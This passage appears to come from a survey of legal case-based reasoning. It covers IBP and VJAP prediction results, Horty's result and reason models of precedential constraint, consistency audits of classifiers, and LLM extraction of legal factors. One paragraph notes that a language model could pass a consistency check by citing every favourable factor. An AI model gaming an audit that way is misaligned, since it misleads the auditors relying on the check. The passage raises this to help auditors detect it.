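A reader can also see how much the prediction depends on the earlier classification of factors. The open-source version's trade-secret database has only two knock-out factors, F19 and F27, so F20 could not explain *MBL* away there and the program would find for Dent. Dent would also win if F16 counted as an ordinary factor, because it would then be the only factor on value. Counting F16 that way would give the wrong result in Precedent A, which the plaintiff won despite F16.

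Bench-Capon's proposal to count F6 under value would avoid that error, but IBP would then abstain. F6 and F16 would conflict, and IBP would retrieve Precedents A and B, with one win for each side, and could not explain Precedent B away. Yet the court in Precedent B gave the disclosure to outsiders as its reason, which concerns secrecy and not value, and IBP has no way to record a court's reason.

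### How well it predicted

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 cases, predicting each from the others. They compared it with programs that predicted outcomes using HYPO's and CATO's methods of comparison, with the issue tree on its own, and with several machine-learning methods. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Factors, Issues and Values*, reproduce the main results:

| Program | Correct, all cases | Abstentions | Correct when it answered |
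|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 1 | 91.9% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 86.5% | 0 | 86.5% |
| CATO's comparisons | 77.8% | 22 | 88.8% |
| Issue tree without precedents | 72.6% | 38 | 86.8% |
| HYPO's comparisons | 68.3% | 50 | 93.4% |

The counts for CATO and the issue tree do not add up to 186, so their percentages are only approximate. Still, using precedents alone or the issue tree alone clearly did worse than combining them. According to Bench-Capon, the closest competitor was a program that learned rules from the cases and scored 88%. Brüninghaus and Ashley reported that IBP's advantage over its competitors was statistically significant, though IBP got only nine more cases right than Naive Bayes.

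When HYPO's method gave an answer, it was right slightly more often than IBP, but IBP answered nearly every time. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that guessing on HYPO's 50 abstentions would have raised its score to about 82%. A court has to decide every case, so an abstention counts as a failure when the goal is to predict outcomes, though an auditor might prefer an abstention to a guess.

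IBP abstained so rarely because its issue tree reduces the number of factor combinations that precedents must cover. CATO's 26 factors can be present or absent in 2<sup>26</sup> combinations, or about 67 million, which no collection of precedents could cover. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues suppose that each of five issues has three factors for each side. Each issue then has 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, combinations, which makes 320 for the whole tree. This reduction requires the issues to be independent. If a strong showing on secrecy could make up for a narrow failure on value, a program would also need precedents for trade-offs between issues.

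IBP achieved its 91.4% using factor lists that human analysts had drawn up after reading the courts' opinions. An opinion explains a decision already made, and a judge may dwell on the facts that support it. Ashley and Brüninghaus acknowledge that their work assumes courts adequately disclose the facts on the losing side, and that legal scholars disagree about this. When an opinion described both the precautions the plaintiff took (F6) and those it neglected (F19), they kept for IBP only the factor the court seemed to emphasise more. That emphasis may have reflected the result, so the lists could have contained hints of the outcome IBP was supposed to predict.

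### When a program supplied the factors

Ashley and Brüninghaus also built SMILE, a program that read short summaries of the facts and assigned CATO's factors to them. It classified new text by finding the most similar examples that people had already labelled. They tried several ways to represent the text. One replaced the names of parties and products with their roles, so that "Dent" became "defendant". Another also used grammar to capture who did what.

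The researchers then gave SMILE's factors to IBP. They describe IBP's own results as "quite strong" and SMILE's as "much weaker", while the combination had "some success" in predicting and explaining outcomes. SMILE's results were weaker even though the researchers had replaced the names and marked "nondisclosure agreement" as a single term by hand. Extraction methods of the time also needed a fact to appear explicitly in the text. Factor ascription was therefore the weak step, and researchers now give this task to language models.

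An error there carries through to the verdict. If SMILE had missed Marlow's disclosure to the suppliers, all the remaining factors on secrecy would favour Marlow, and IBP would decide the issue for Marlow without checking any precedents. Its explanation would accurately describe the computation, but it would mislead readers about the dispute because it would omit the disclosure.

### Adding values

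IBP can show that precedents favour Marlow on secrecy, but it can't explain why a promise and a locked cabinet should outweigh a disclosure. In *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction using Argument Schemes*, Grabmair (2016) tried to supply that reason with a program called VJAP. It keeps an issue tree much like IBP's but also represents values (the interests that trade-secret law is meant to serve) and how facts affect them. In Marlow's case, these values might include an owner's interest in confidential information and the public's interest in using what is freely available.

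VJAP builds a graph of arguments for each case, weighs the effects on values and compares the balance with trade-offs in precedents. It computes a confidence measure from the graph to predict the winner (Grabmair, 2017, *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*). It generates a written justification for the prediction.

A program can reason from values when no precedent contains the right factors, but values are harder to check. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues point out that courts often do not mention values, that different factors can serve the same value to different degrees, and that researchers have not agreed on how to compare sets of values. VJAP learns the weights for its trade-offs from data. An auditor can trace how a weight affected the prediction, but it is hard to dispute a weight the way a lawyer can dispute a precedent.

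### Why explain by issues

A program could instead explain a verdict by pooling all the factors and comparing whole cases, but this can permit arguments that make little legal sense. In Bench-Capon's example, the defendant bribed an employee and the plaintiff cites a precedent that involved deception. As in CATO, the plaintiff can reply that a bribe is just as improper. A pooled comparison also permits the reply that the deception is cancelled out because the earlier plaintiff's information was available elsewhere. That reply satisfies the formal rules, but availability has nothing to do with how the defendant behaved.

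Issues prevent such mismatches and allow a party to rely on part of a precedent. In *Mason*, the court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade even though others could easily duplicate it. Bench-Capon uses *Mason* to support the plaintiff on the issue of value in the bribery case, although *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribe. In the same way, Dent could not distinguish *Trandes* on secrecy by pointing to the chemist, because the chemist bears on value, a separate issue.

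The drawback is that the tree excludes compromises between issues. The *Restatement* itself lists the extent of precautions and the ease of duplication together, among the things to weigh when deciding whether information is a trade secret. Bench-Capon accepts that a program could weigh them all at that higher level, and suggests testing what difference this would make.

Explanations by issue can also be tedious. In *Explaining Legal Decisions Using IRAC*, Bench-Capon complains that they work through the issues one by one without identifying the point that decided the case. He proposes using IRAC, a format taught in American law schools, in which students state the issue, the rule, its application and the conclusion. For Case Y, the explanation would start with whether Marlow had maintained secrecy despite showing the formula to two suppliers.

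Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, adds that an explanation should give the reason one factor prevailed. Security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering in *Mason*, but they did not save the plaintiff's case in *MBL* because they came too late, when competitors already had the information. IBP gives only factor numbers, so readers have to work out such reasons themselves.

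### Faithfulness by construction

IBP's main advantage for an audit is that its explanation is a trace of the computation. The printout shows the retrieved cases the program used and, for each issue, the favored side that it passed up the tree. No separate component writes reasons to fit the verdict afterward. IBP's explanations are therefore faithful by construction, as long as the step that turns the trace into readable text does not alter it.

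An auditor can confirm this by deleting Dent's promise. Case Y then has the same factors as Precedent B. IBP now retrieves Precedent B as well as the three real cases on the secrecy issue, and it cannot explain Precedent B away. It no longer predicts a win for Marlow. The original program abstains, and the open-source version finds for Dent.

The trace also shows that, without the promise, no factor bears on misappropriation, so the open-source version awards that issue to Marlow by default. This default is reasonable for a published opinion, where silence often means that nobody disputed the point, but it is a poor rule for a raw case record, where silence may mean that Marlow has no evidence that Dent owed any duty.

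A faithful explanation can include reasons whose removal would not change the verdict. A later program in the same tradition explained *Boeing* from its own proof trace. The program cited a nondisclosure agreement to establish a confidential relationship, but it also found that the defendant had used improper means. Either finding is enough for misappropriation. If an auditor deleted the agreement and Boeing still won, this would not show that the explanation was false.

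A faithful explanation can still be legally weak. IBP counted *Boeing* in Marlow's favour because it shares F4, F6 and F10 with Case Y. But Boeing's outsiders had to keep the drawings confidential (F12), whereas Marlow's suppliers had no such duty. In *Trandes*, the court noted that the plaintiff had given out only one demonstration disk, in confidence. IBP tries to explain away precedents that contradict its hypothesis, but it does not check whether those supporting it were stronger cases than Marlow's. Dent's lawyer could challenge the use of both precedents on the secrecy issue without affecting the finding of a confidential relationship. If both were excluded, only *MBL* would remain, and IBP would predict a win for Dent.

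## Testing decisions for consistency with earlier cases

IBP predicts how a court would probably decide, and a court can depart from a prediction without contradicting any earlier decision. An auditor who checks a language model for consistency has to distinguish verdicts that are merely unlikely from verdicts that earlier cases rule out. Formal models of precedential constraint make this distinction. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, proposed two such models in 2011, the result model and the reason model. Both use factor lists like CATO's.

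### The result model

The result model formalises what lawyers call *a fortiori* reasoning: if a plaintiff won, a plaintiff with a stronger case must win too. A set of decided cases is a case base. A precedent in the case base forces a new case for the precedent's winner if two conditions hold:

1. The new case contains every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
2. The new case contains no factor against that side that the precedent lacked.

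Whenever a condition fails, the losing side can distinguish the precedent in CATO's sense. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) therefore states the test as a search for relevant differences between the precedent and the new case, and the precedent forces the outcome exactly when there are no such differences.

Precedent A forces a decision for the plaintiff in Case X. The plaintiff in Precedent A won with F4 (nondisclosure agreement) and F6 (security measures) in its favor and F16 (reverse-engineerable) against it. Case X also contains F4 and F6, and F16 is the defendant's only factor, so both conditions hold. The additional factor F21, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, only strengthens the plaintiff's case. A language model that found for the defendant in Case X would contradict Precedent A, whatever reasons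 it gave.

Under the result model, either verdict in Case Y, Marlow's dispute with Dent, is consistent with the earlier cases. Precedent A does not require a win for Marlow, because Marlow disclosed the formula to outsiders (F10) and the plaintiff in that case did not. Precedent B does not require a win for Dent, because Dent signed a promise (F4) and the defendant in that case did not.

### The reason model

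The reason model also takes account of the reason each court gave. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets it out in these terms:

- *Reason.* A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. It is at least as strong as any smaller set it contains.
- *Case.* A case is a triple (X, r, s), where X is the set of factors present, s is the winner and r is the rule the court applied. The rule has the form U → s, where U is a reason for s and every factor in U is present in X.
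- *Priority.* A decision ranks the court's reason above the loser's factors. Formally, V < W if V is any set of the loser's factors present in X, and W is any set of factors for the winner that contains U.
- *Inconsistency.* A case base is inconsistent if it contains two opposed priorities, V < W and W < V.
- *Constraint.* Given a consistent case base, a court may decide a new case for a side on a particular reason only if the case base stays consistent once the decision joins it.

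The court in Precedent A cited F4, so its decision creates the priority {F16} < {F4}. It also creates {F16} < {F4, F6}, because adding a factor for the plaintiff cannot weaken the plaintiff's reason. The court in Precedent B cited F10, which creates {F6} < {F10} and {F6} < {F10, F16}. Neither decision ranks F4 against F10, because neither case contained both. The two precedents are consistent.

In Case X, the defendant's only available reason is F16. A decision for the defendant on that reason would rank F16 above every set of the plaintiff's factors in the case, including F4 alone. That priority, {F4} < {F16}, is the reverse of the one in Precedent A, so the plaintiff must win.

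Case Y offers each side three possible reasons:

| Winner | Stated reason | Priority it would create | Opposed priority | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | F10 | {F4, F6} < {F10} | None | Yes |
| Dent | F16 | {F4} < {F16} | {F16} < {F4}, Precedent A | No |
| Dent | F10 and F16 | {F4, F6} < {F10, F16} | None | Yes |
| Marlow | F4 | {F10, F16} < {F4} | None | Yes |
| Marlow | F6 | {F10} < {F6} | {F6} < {F10}, Precedent B | No |
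| Marlow | F4 and F6 | {F10, F16} < {F4, F6} | None | Yes |

A decision for Dent based on the disclosure to suppliers would be consistent with Precedent A. F16 was the only factor favoring the defendant in that case, so the precedent ranks the promise (F4) above F16 alone and leaves open whether a disclosure outweighs a promise. A decision for Dent on the ground that a chemist could work out the formula (F16) would be inconsistent, because it would rank F16 above F4, and Precedent A ranks F4 above F16.

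A decision for Marlow based on the promise would be consistent with Precedent B, because the plaintiff there had no promise for the court to weigh against the disclosure. A decision based only on the locked cabinet would be inconsistent. It would rank security measures (F6) above disclosure (F10), but the plaintiff in Precedent B also had security measures and lost because of a disclosure.

This check is quick to run by hand. If the case base is consistent, a precedent won by the other side rules out a stated reason when the precedent contains that reason and the new case contains the precedent's reason. Precedent A contains F16, and Case Y contains Precedent A's reason, F4, so Dent cannot win on F16. Dent can win on F10 because Precedent A does not contain it.

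An auditor can therefore use the reason model to check reasons as well as verdicts. Suppose a language model finds for Dent and explains that a chemist could have derived the formula from a tin of paint. The verdict passes the result model's test, and a lawyer might well find the explanation plausible. But the explanation contradicts Precedent A, and an auditor can show this from the factor lists and the two stated reasons.

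### What a stated reason adds

A stated reason can also settle cases that the result model leaves open. Suppose Marlow had kept no locked cabinet and had shown the formula to nobody, so that the case contained only F4 and F16. Under the result model, Precedent A would not force a win for Marlow, because the plaintiff in that case also had security measures. But the court in Precedent A cited only the promise, so it treated the security measures as unnecessary, and under the reason model Marlow must win. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which every court cites all the factors in the winner's favour.

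This extra constraint holds only if later courts accept the reason as stated. If a court may reread Precedent A as resting on both the promise and the security measures, it is again free to decide the case without the cabinet for either side.

The same feature gives a language model an easy way to pass the check. The more factors a justification cites, the harder it is for a precedent to rule it out, which is why both combined reasons in the table are allowed. A model that always cited every factor in the winner's favour would fail only when no reason could make the verdict consistent with the earlier cases. An auditor should require the model to name the factors it considers sufficient, or accept that the check has tested little beyond the verdict.

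A stricter account of precedent would bind a court whenever the earlier court's reason applies to the new case. Case Y contains both F4 and F10, so both precedents would be binding and the court would have to find for both sides. The reason model avoids this by letting a court distinguish a precedent, as long as it respects the priorities already set.

A court can add to the law even when it follows a precedent. If Marlow wins because of the promise, the court applies the rule from Precedent A but also ranks the promise above a disclosure to outsiders, which no earlier decision did. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) credits this observation to Horty and Bench-Capon, and adds that such a decision cannot reverse an outcome that earlier cases already settled.

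An auditor should therefore add each of a model's decisions to the case base before checking the next one. This catches the contradiction between the decisions on Marlow and on Pell, the glue maker whose case contained F4, F6 and F16. If Marlow wins on the promise, F4 outranks both F10 and F16. If the model then finds against Pell because a chemist could work out the glue, it ranks F16 above F4, which contradicts the first decision even if no court has decided a similar case. The order of decisions also matters. If the model had started by finding for Dent on the disclosure, that decision would have ranked F10 above F4, and either sequence could be consistent throughout.

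### Precedents that force little

The five factors in the running cases can be present or absent in 32 combinations. Under the result model, Precedent A forces a decision for the plaintiff in four of these, and Precedent B forces a decision for the defendant in two. Under the reason model, which takes the precedents' stated reasons into account, the total rises from six to twelve. Across all 26 of CATO's factors, the same two precedents force a decision in only one combination in 4,096 under the reason model.

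Real disputes are not spread evenly over the combinations, and a larger case base would force the outcome in more of them. But a model can easily have a perfect consistency record because hardly any precedents applied to its cases. Even an empty case base is consistent, as van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. They call a case base complete if it forces an outcome for every possible set of facts, and they prove that no finite case base can be complete when two opposing scales have no upper limit. An auditor who reports that a model never contradicted a precedent should also report how many of its decisions the precedents constrained.

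### When the precedents already conflict

Courts sometimes contradict each other, and the basic reason model doesn't work when they do. Suppose Precedent C has the same factors as Precedent A, but the defendant won on F16. The case base would then contain both {F16} < {F4} and {F4} < {F16}. No further decision can remove this conflict, so a rule that requires the case base to be consistent would forbid every verdict in every new case.

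Canavotto studies a remedy suggested by Horty: forbidding only decisions that introduce a new inconsistency. Under this rule, the plaintiff must still win Case X. A win for the defendant on F16 would rank F16 above the pair F4 and F21, while Precedent A ranks that pair above F16. This conflict would be new because Precedent C did not contain F21. In Case Y, however, Dent may now win on F16, because the decision would create the same priorities as Precedent C and so add no conflict.

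Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permissible decision under this rule, and that the rule never requires it to find for both sides. The check also takes little computation. Comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million comparisons with CATO's factors, since the number doubles with each factor. An equivalent procedure needs one comparison for each precedent that the other side won and at most two for each precedent that the same side won, so the 186 cases used to test IBP would require at most 372 comparisons.

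The rule is rather lenient for an audit, though, because a single bad decision allows others like it, as Precedent C does for Dent. If the case base includes the model's own outputs, a model that contradicts itself once can repeat the mistake without failing the check again. It is safer to record the first conflict and keep that output out of the case base.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises the principle that, when precedents conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. It models a hierarchy based on the civil courts of England and Wales, in which county courts bind no other court and the Supreme Court can overrule itself. In one example, six precedents are relevant to a new case but support different outcomes. Two are excluded because county courts decided them, and a third because the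 Supreme Court later overruled it. The principle helps an auditor choose between court decisions, but it is less useful for conflicting outputs of the same language model, which have dates but no difference in rank.

### Checking issue by issue

Both models so far compare whole cases, so they have the same weakness as the pooled comparisons that IBP avoids. Under both models, the promise outranks the chemist's ability to work out the formula in Precedent A, although the two bear on different issues and the court may never have weighed one against the other.

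Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extend the result model to a factor hierarchy like CATO's. Precedents in their version can force a finding on any issue or intermediate concern, as well as the final verdict. The definition works upwards from the facts. A case base forces a finding in a new case if the finding has already been made there, or if some precedent made the same finding and meets two conditions:

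1. Every factor that supported the finding in the precedent is present in the new case, or other precedents force it there.
2. Every factor that counts against the finding in the new case, including any that precedents force, was also present in the precedent.

"Factor" here includes the concerns and issues higher up. Precedents cannot force the factors at the bottom, which come directly from the facts.

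In Case Y, this narrows the dispute. Suppose the court in Precedent A found for the plaintiff on value, secrecy and confidential relationship. With factors assigned to issues as in IBP, the results are as follows:

- *Confidential relationship.* F4 supports it in both cases and nothing counts against it, so Precedent A forces this issue for Marlow.
- *Value.* F16 is the only relevant factor in both cases. The court in Precedent A found the information valuable despite F16, so Precedent A forces this issue for Marlow too.
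- *Secrecy.* F10 counts against Marlow and was absent from Precedent A. F4 counts for Marlow and was absent from Precedent B. Neither precedent forces this issue.

The disagreement is therefore entirely about secrecy, the issue IBP also identified. If a language model finds for Dent because the formula had no value, an auditor can identify value as the issue it got wrong. The precedents do, however, allow a finding for Dent on secrecy.

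The hierarchical version can also use part of a precedent. A defendant may have won a case in which the court accepted that the information was a trade secret but found no misappropriation. The trade secret finding can still help a later plaintiff. IBP records only the overall winner, so it can't use this finding. However, the hierarchical version requires someone to record what each court decided on every issue, and opinions don't always make this clear.

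Van Woerkom and colleagues also drop CATO's distinction between strong and weak links, which someone had to assign in advance, and let the precedents determine relative strength. Their model has downplaying built in, since a difference lower in the hierarchy no longer matters once both cases share the finding above it. They illustrate this with two cases in which courts had found a trade secret, one because of efforts to maintain secrecy and the other because the information was valuable. The example shows how the logic works, but trade-secret law requires both secrecy efforts and value, so an auditor would need a tree like IBP's to stop one from replacing the other.

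In this model, adding precedents can undo a conclusion, which never happens in the ordinary result model. Suppose a plaintiff won because the information was a trade secret, and the court found that nobody could have obtained it legitimately. This precedent forces a win for a new plaintiff with a trade secret, as long as it is unsettled whether the new plaintiff's information was legitimately obtainable. Suppose another court then holds that information already known or available was legitimately obtainable. If the new plaintiff's information was known or available, the same finding applies to it. The new plaintiff then has a weakness that the first plaintiff lacked, so the first precedent no longer forces a win. An auditor has to test a decision against the precedents that existed when the language model made it, because later ones may make a sound decision look wrong.

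*The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) shows that ignoring the levels in a hierarchy of factors can remove constraints that earlier cases impose and add constraints that they don't. In its example, two parents decide whether their children may have ice cream. Emma folded her clothes, so she behaved at home, but she was inattentive in class, so she misbehaved at school. One parent lets her have ice cream because good behaviour at home matters more. Max made his bed and interrupted his teacher. His factors are different from Emma's, but he also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so the earlier decision requires the other parent to say yes. A flat list of factors would lose this constraint, because nobody has ranked making a bed against interrupting a teacher.

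The opposite error is to infer a ranking that the earlier decision never made. For example, a child might fold her clothes, hand in her homework and be inattentive in class, and her parents might decide that she behaved well both at home and at school. A flat list of these factors ranks folding clothes above inattention. If the next child folds his clothes and is inattentive but hands in no homework, the flat list forces the parents to decide that he behaved well, even though they never decided that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school. Precedent A's ranking of the promise above the chemist may be spurious for the same reason.

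Bench-Capon accepts that precedent constrains decisions at the level of issues, but not at the intermediate levels. Issues come from statutes and leading cases, and judges have to resolve them, whereas CATO's developers devised its intermediate concerns to describe how judges reason. Canavotto and Horty concede that he may be right about trade secrets, but defend intermediate factors as part of a wider account of reasoning about norms. For an audit of legal decisions, this favours testing consistency at the level of issues and not at the intermediate levels. A judge would recognise a problem if a model contradicted a court's finding on secrecy, but it is less clear that a judge would see one if the model contradicted a knowledge engineer's category.

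### Explaining a classifier by citing its training cases

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as a win for the plaintiff or for the defendant. It learns from examples with known outcomes, and these examples closely resemble decided cases. Prakken and Ratsma use this resemblance to explain a classifier's outputs without access to its internal workings. They need only the training examples, the outcome each feature supports, and the output.

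The explanation is a dispute between a proponent and an opponent of the output. The proponent cites a training case that has the same outcome and shares with the current case at least one factor favouring that outcome. The opponent attacks the citation with a relevant difference or a counterexample, and the proponent has to answer. The citation stands if the proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whatever moves the opponent chooses.

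If Precedents A and B were training cases and a classifier found for Marlow, the dispute would run much like the exchange between the two lawyers in CATO. To defend the citation of Precedent A, the proponent would need a reason to discount the disclosure to the suppliers. Prakken and Ratsma leave such reasons to more detailed models, such as one with CATO's hierarchy. The reader learns which assumptions would justify the output. By contrast, the opponent would find no relevant difference between Case X and Precedent A.

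As Prakken and Ratsma state, the dispute does not show how the classifier reached its output. The method is a useful check on consistency because it can expose an output that no training case supports, but it provides no evidence of faithfulness. In their experiments with three datasets, they also found it hard to choose among the many possible explanations and to keep the number of features in each one manageable.

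### How far datasets obey the constraint

If training examples are to serve as precedents, they should not contradict each other too often. Van Woerkom and colleagues (2024) measured this using the result model with dimensions, in which a case is at least as strong as another only if it is at least as strong on every dimension. A case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome for it.

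They also counted landmarks, the cases whose outcome no other case forces. Any outcome that the whole case base forces also follows from the landmarks alone.

The researchers let statistics determine which way each feature pointed, using either its correlation with the outcome or logistic regression, which fits all the features together. These are the results for seven of their nine datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Consistent, using correlation | Consistent, using regression | Landmarks, using regression |
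|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 88 |
| COMPAS, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 18 |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 462 |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% | 90 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% | 23 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% | 6,009 |

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts have used to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset records whether people the program assessed reoffended within two years. The dataset's consistency is extremely low, mainly because of a few outliers. One landmark is a 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences who did not reoffend. Under the result model, no one with a lower risk on every scale should have reoffended either, so his case alone forces about 4,000 outcomes. The case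 of a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no earlier offences forces nearly 5,000 outcomes towards reoffending.

A few extreme decisions that conflict with all the others can make the consistency percentage low even if most decisions are correct. An auditor who found 8% consistency in a language model's decisions should therefore look for those extreme decisions first.

Van Woerkom and colleagues give a more basic reason for the poor fit. Reoffending is not a decision, and nobody reoffends or refrains in order to follow a precedent. To test this explanation, they kept only age and earlier offences and relabelled each person using a simple rule that predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose to 100%, but this was guaranteed because the rule never treats a younger person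 or a person with more offences as a lower risk. The experiment shows that the measure can detect such a rule, but it doesn't show that human decision-makers follow one.

In the welfare data, which also come from a rule, distance on its own favours neither outcome. The invented benefit covers visits to a spouse in hospital, and the hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient. Correlation gave distance a tiny positive weight and regression a tiny negative one, and this chance difference in sign accounts for the gap between 71.1% and 48.5%. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the rule to match, consistency reached 100%.

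Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow an example from Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together might be a reason to go. Legal factors can interact in the same way. The result model and the reason model both assume that such reversals do not happen, so when one does, they can classify a sensible decision as inconsistent with earlier cases.

A high percentage should be interpreted just as carefully. Regression raised the consistency of the phone-company data from 59.2% to 95.6%, which the researchers take as a sign that regression is the better method. But it also turned 6,009 of the 7,010 cases (about 86%) into landmarks, meaning that no other case forced their outcome. Much of the improvement may have come from cases no longer being comparable.

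None of these datasets contains decisions by judges. The tort dataset covers every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, with outcomes computed from a formula for the Dutch rule. The figures help show which kinds of data fit the result model, but not how consistent courts are, or how consistent a language model would be on disputes like Marlow's.

### Classifiers described in logic

Liu and colleagues consider classifiers that take a set of factors and return a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant, or no determinate answer. Such a classifier is two-way monotone if adding factors that favor the winner, or removing factors that favor the loser, never changes a win. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some two-way monotone classifier, defined for every combination of factors, agrees with every case in the case base.

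To cover the reason model, they reduce each precedent to the court's reason and the loser's factors. Precedent A becomes a win for the plaintiff with F4 against F16, and Precedent B becomes a win for the defendant with F10 against F6. The case without the cabinet went to Marlow because it matches the reduced Precedent A exactly.

An auditor can also use the theorem to test a model when there are no precedents. If the model finds for the plaintiff in one case, and then for the defendant when the only change is an added factor that favours the plaintiff, the two decisions form an inconsistent case base. No set of reasons could reconcile them, provided that the factor always favours the plaintiff.

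Di Florio and colleagues use the same kind of logic to handle dates and courts. They present their framework as a foundation for tools that would verify the outputs of legal classifiers, but it is theoretical, and they report no test on a trained classifier.

### Using the cases as the classifier

Another approach produces its output by comparing cases, so the explanation describes the actual computation, as it does with IBP. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested a program that starts from a default outcome. Past cases with the opposite outcome can attack the default, and more specific cases can attack those in turn. The program ignores any past case with a feature that the new case lacks. If the default survives, it becomes the output, and the explanation records the attacks and defences.

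The program took its yes-or-no features from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. It was almost as accurate as the trees. On COMPAS, with race and a redundant age category removed, it predicted 66.3% of outcomes correctly, compared with 67.5% for the trees. On a set of 2,000 welfare cases, the figures were 99.5% and 99.6%. The program's representation of COMPAS was about 91% smaller than the trees, though Paulino-Passos and Toni did not test whether people found it easier to understand. Unlike HYPO's descendants, the program does not require each feature to favour a particular side, so it can accept patterns that the reason model would reject.

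The program's accuracy on COMPAS depended heavily on how Paulino-Passos and Toni handled cases with identical features but opposite outcomes. Across a range of settings, accuracy averaged 49.1% when they kept these cases, 57.3% when they removed them, and 64.1% when they replaced each such group with a single case that had the majority outcome. They therefore prefer the majority method, which makes sense when contradictions are noise, as they largely are in data about reoffending. Court decisions are different because a single supreme court ruling can outweigh any number of contrary rulings from lower courts.

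## How well language models find factors and argue from them

All the consistency checks start from an existing list of factors. For CATO and IBP, people read each case and wrote the list. Anyone auditing many of a language model's decisions will want a model to list the factors, and will need to know how often it gets a factor wrong and how well models argue from the factors they are given.

### Where a list of factors comes from

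Legal experts distilled CATO's 26 factors from accounts of decided cases. Gray, Savelka and colleagues presented a similar list of 19 factors for US traffic stops in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors* (2022). Police who stop a car for a traffic offence need reasonable suspicion of drugs before they can hold the driver until a sniffer dog arrives. Officers and courts treat the listed factors as suspicious, including nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and anything that might mask the smell of drugs. Legal experts compiled the list from their experience of litigation and from hundreds of opinions.

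Because such a list is drawn from what officers and courts mention, it can include factors the law does not allow them to count. One of the 19 factors is the driver's refusal to consent to a search. US law forbids treating a refusal as a sign of drugs, but Gray and colleagues found that refusals appeared often in cases where the court found suspicion and rarely in the others. A model that cited the refusal would be giving a reason that was true of the case but legally improper.

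Compiling a list by hand is slow, so Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, had language models draft one for the same legal question. The models read 50 opinions in batches of ten. The prompt defined a factor and gave an example from trade-secret law, but contained nothing about drug stops beyond the question itself. A person unfamiliar with the field then read three cases and refined the draft, merging duplicates and drawing clearer boundaries between factors. Gray and colleagues also tried having the models refine the draft.

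To compare the lists, the researchers labelled opinions with the factors from each list and trained two statistical programs, ElasticNet and Random Forest, to predict from the labels whether the court had found suspicion. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Factor list | Who labelled the opinions | ElasticNet | Random Forest |
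|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts' list | Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experts' list | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Models' draft, refined by a person | Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Models' draft, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |

When models did the refining as well, no score exceeded 0.36. The choice of labelling model mattered about as much as the choice of list. Smaller differences mean little, because the test set was a fifth of the cases, at most 35 of the 174.

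Prediction is also an indirect test of a list of factors. The models drew up their lists from the parts of each opinion where the court analysed the facts and stated its conclusion, and the prompt required each factor to directly support that conclusion. Such lists would seldom include facts that the court passed over, which an auditor may particularly want to ask about.

The breadth of each factor matters too. One refined factor in the 2024 study combined nervous behaviour with evasive answers, which the experts' list treats as separate factors. Under the broader factor, a driver who sweated and a driver who changed his story have the same list of factors, so a decision about one could bind a court deciding the other's case.

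### Labelling texts with factors

For the 2022 study, six law students and a recent graduate labelled the sentences of 211 opinions. They had 10 to 15 hours of training, a glossary and written guidelines, and a legal expert corrected their first attempts. At least two of them labelled each case. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

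Here p<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of labels on which two annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. The average was 0.57, so the annotators achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. It rose from 0.54 in the first hundred cases to 0.60 in the second, which suggests that practice reduced disagreement.

A legal professional made the final decision on disputed labels, and the researchers used the resulting labels to train RoBERTa, an early language model. They scored it with F1, which combines the proportion of its labels that were correct with the proportion of correct labels that it found. The overall F1 of 0.98 is misleading because about 93% of the test labels marked sentences with no factor. F1 was only 0.63 when averaged across label types, which counts rare factors as much as common ones. RoBERTa never correctly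 identified some of the rarest factors, such as an expensive vehicle.

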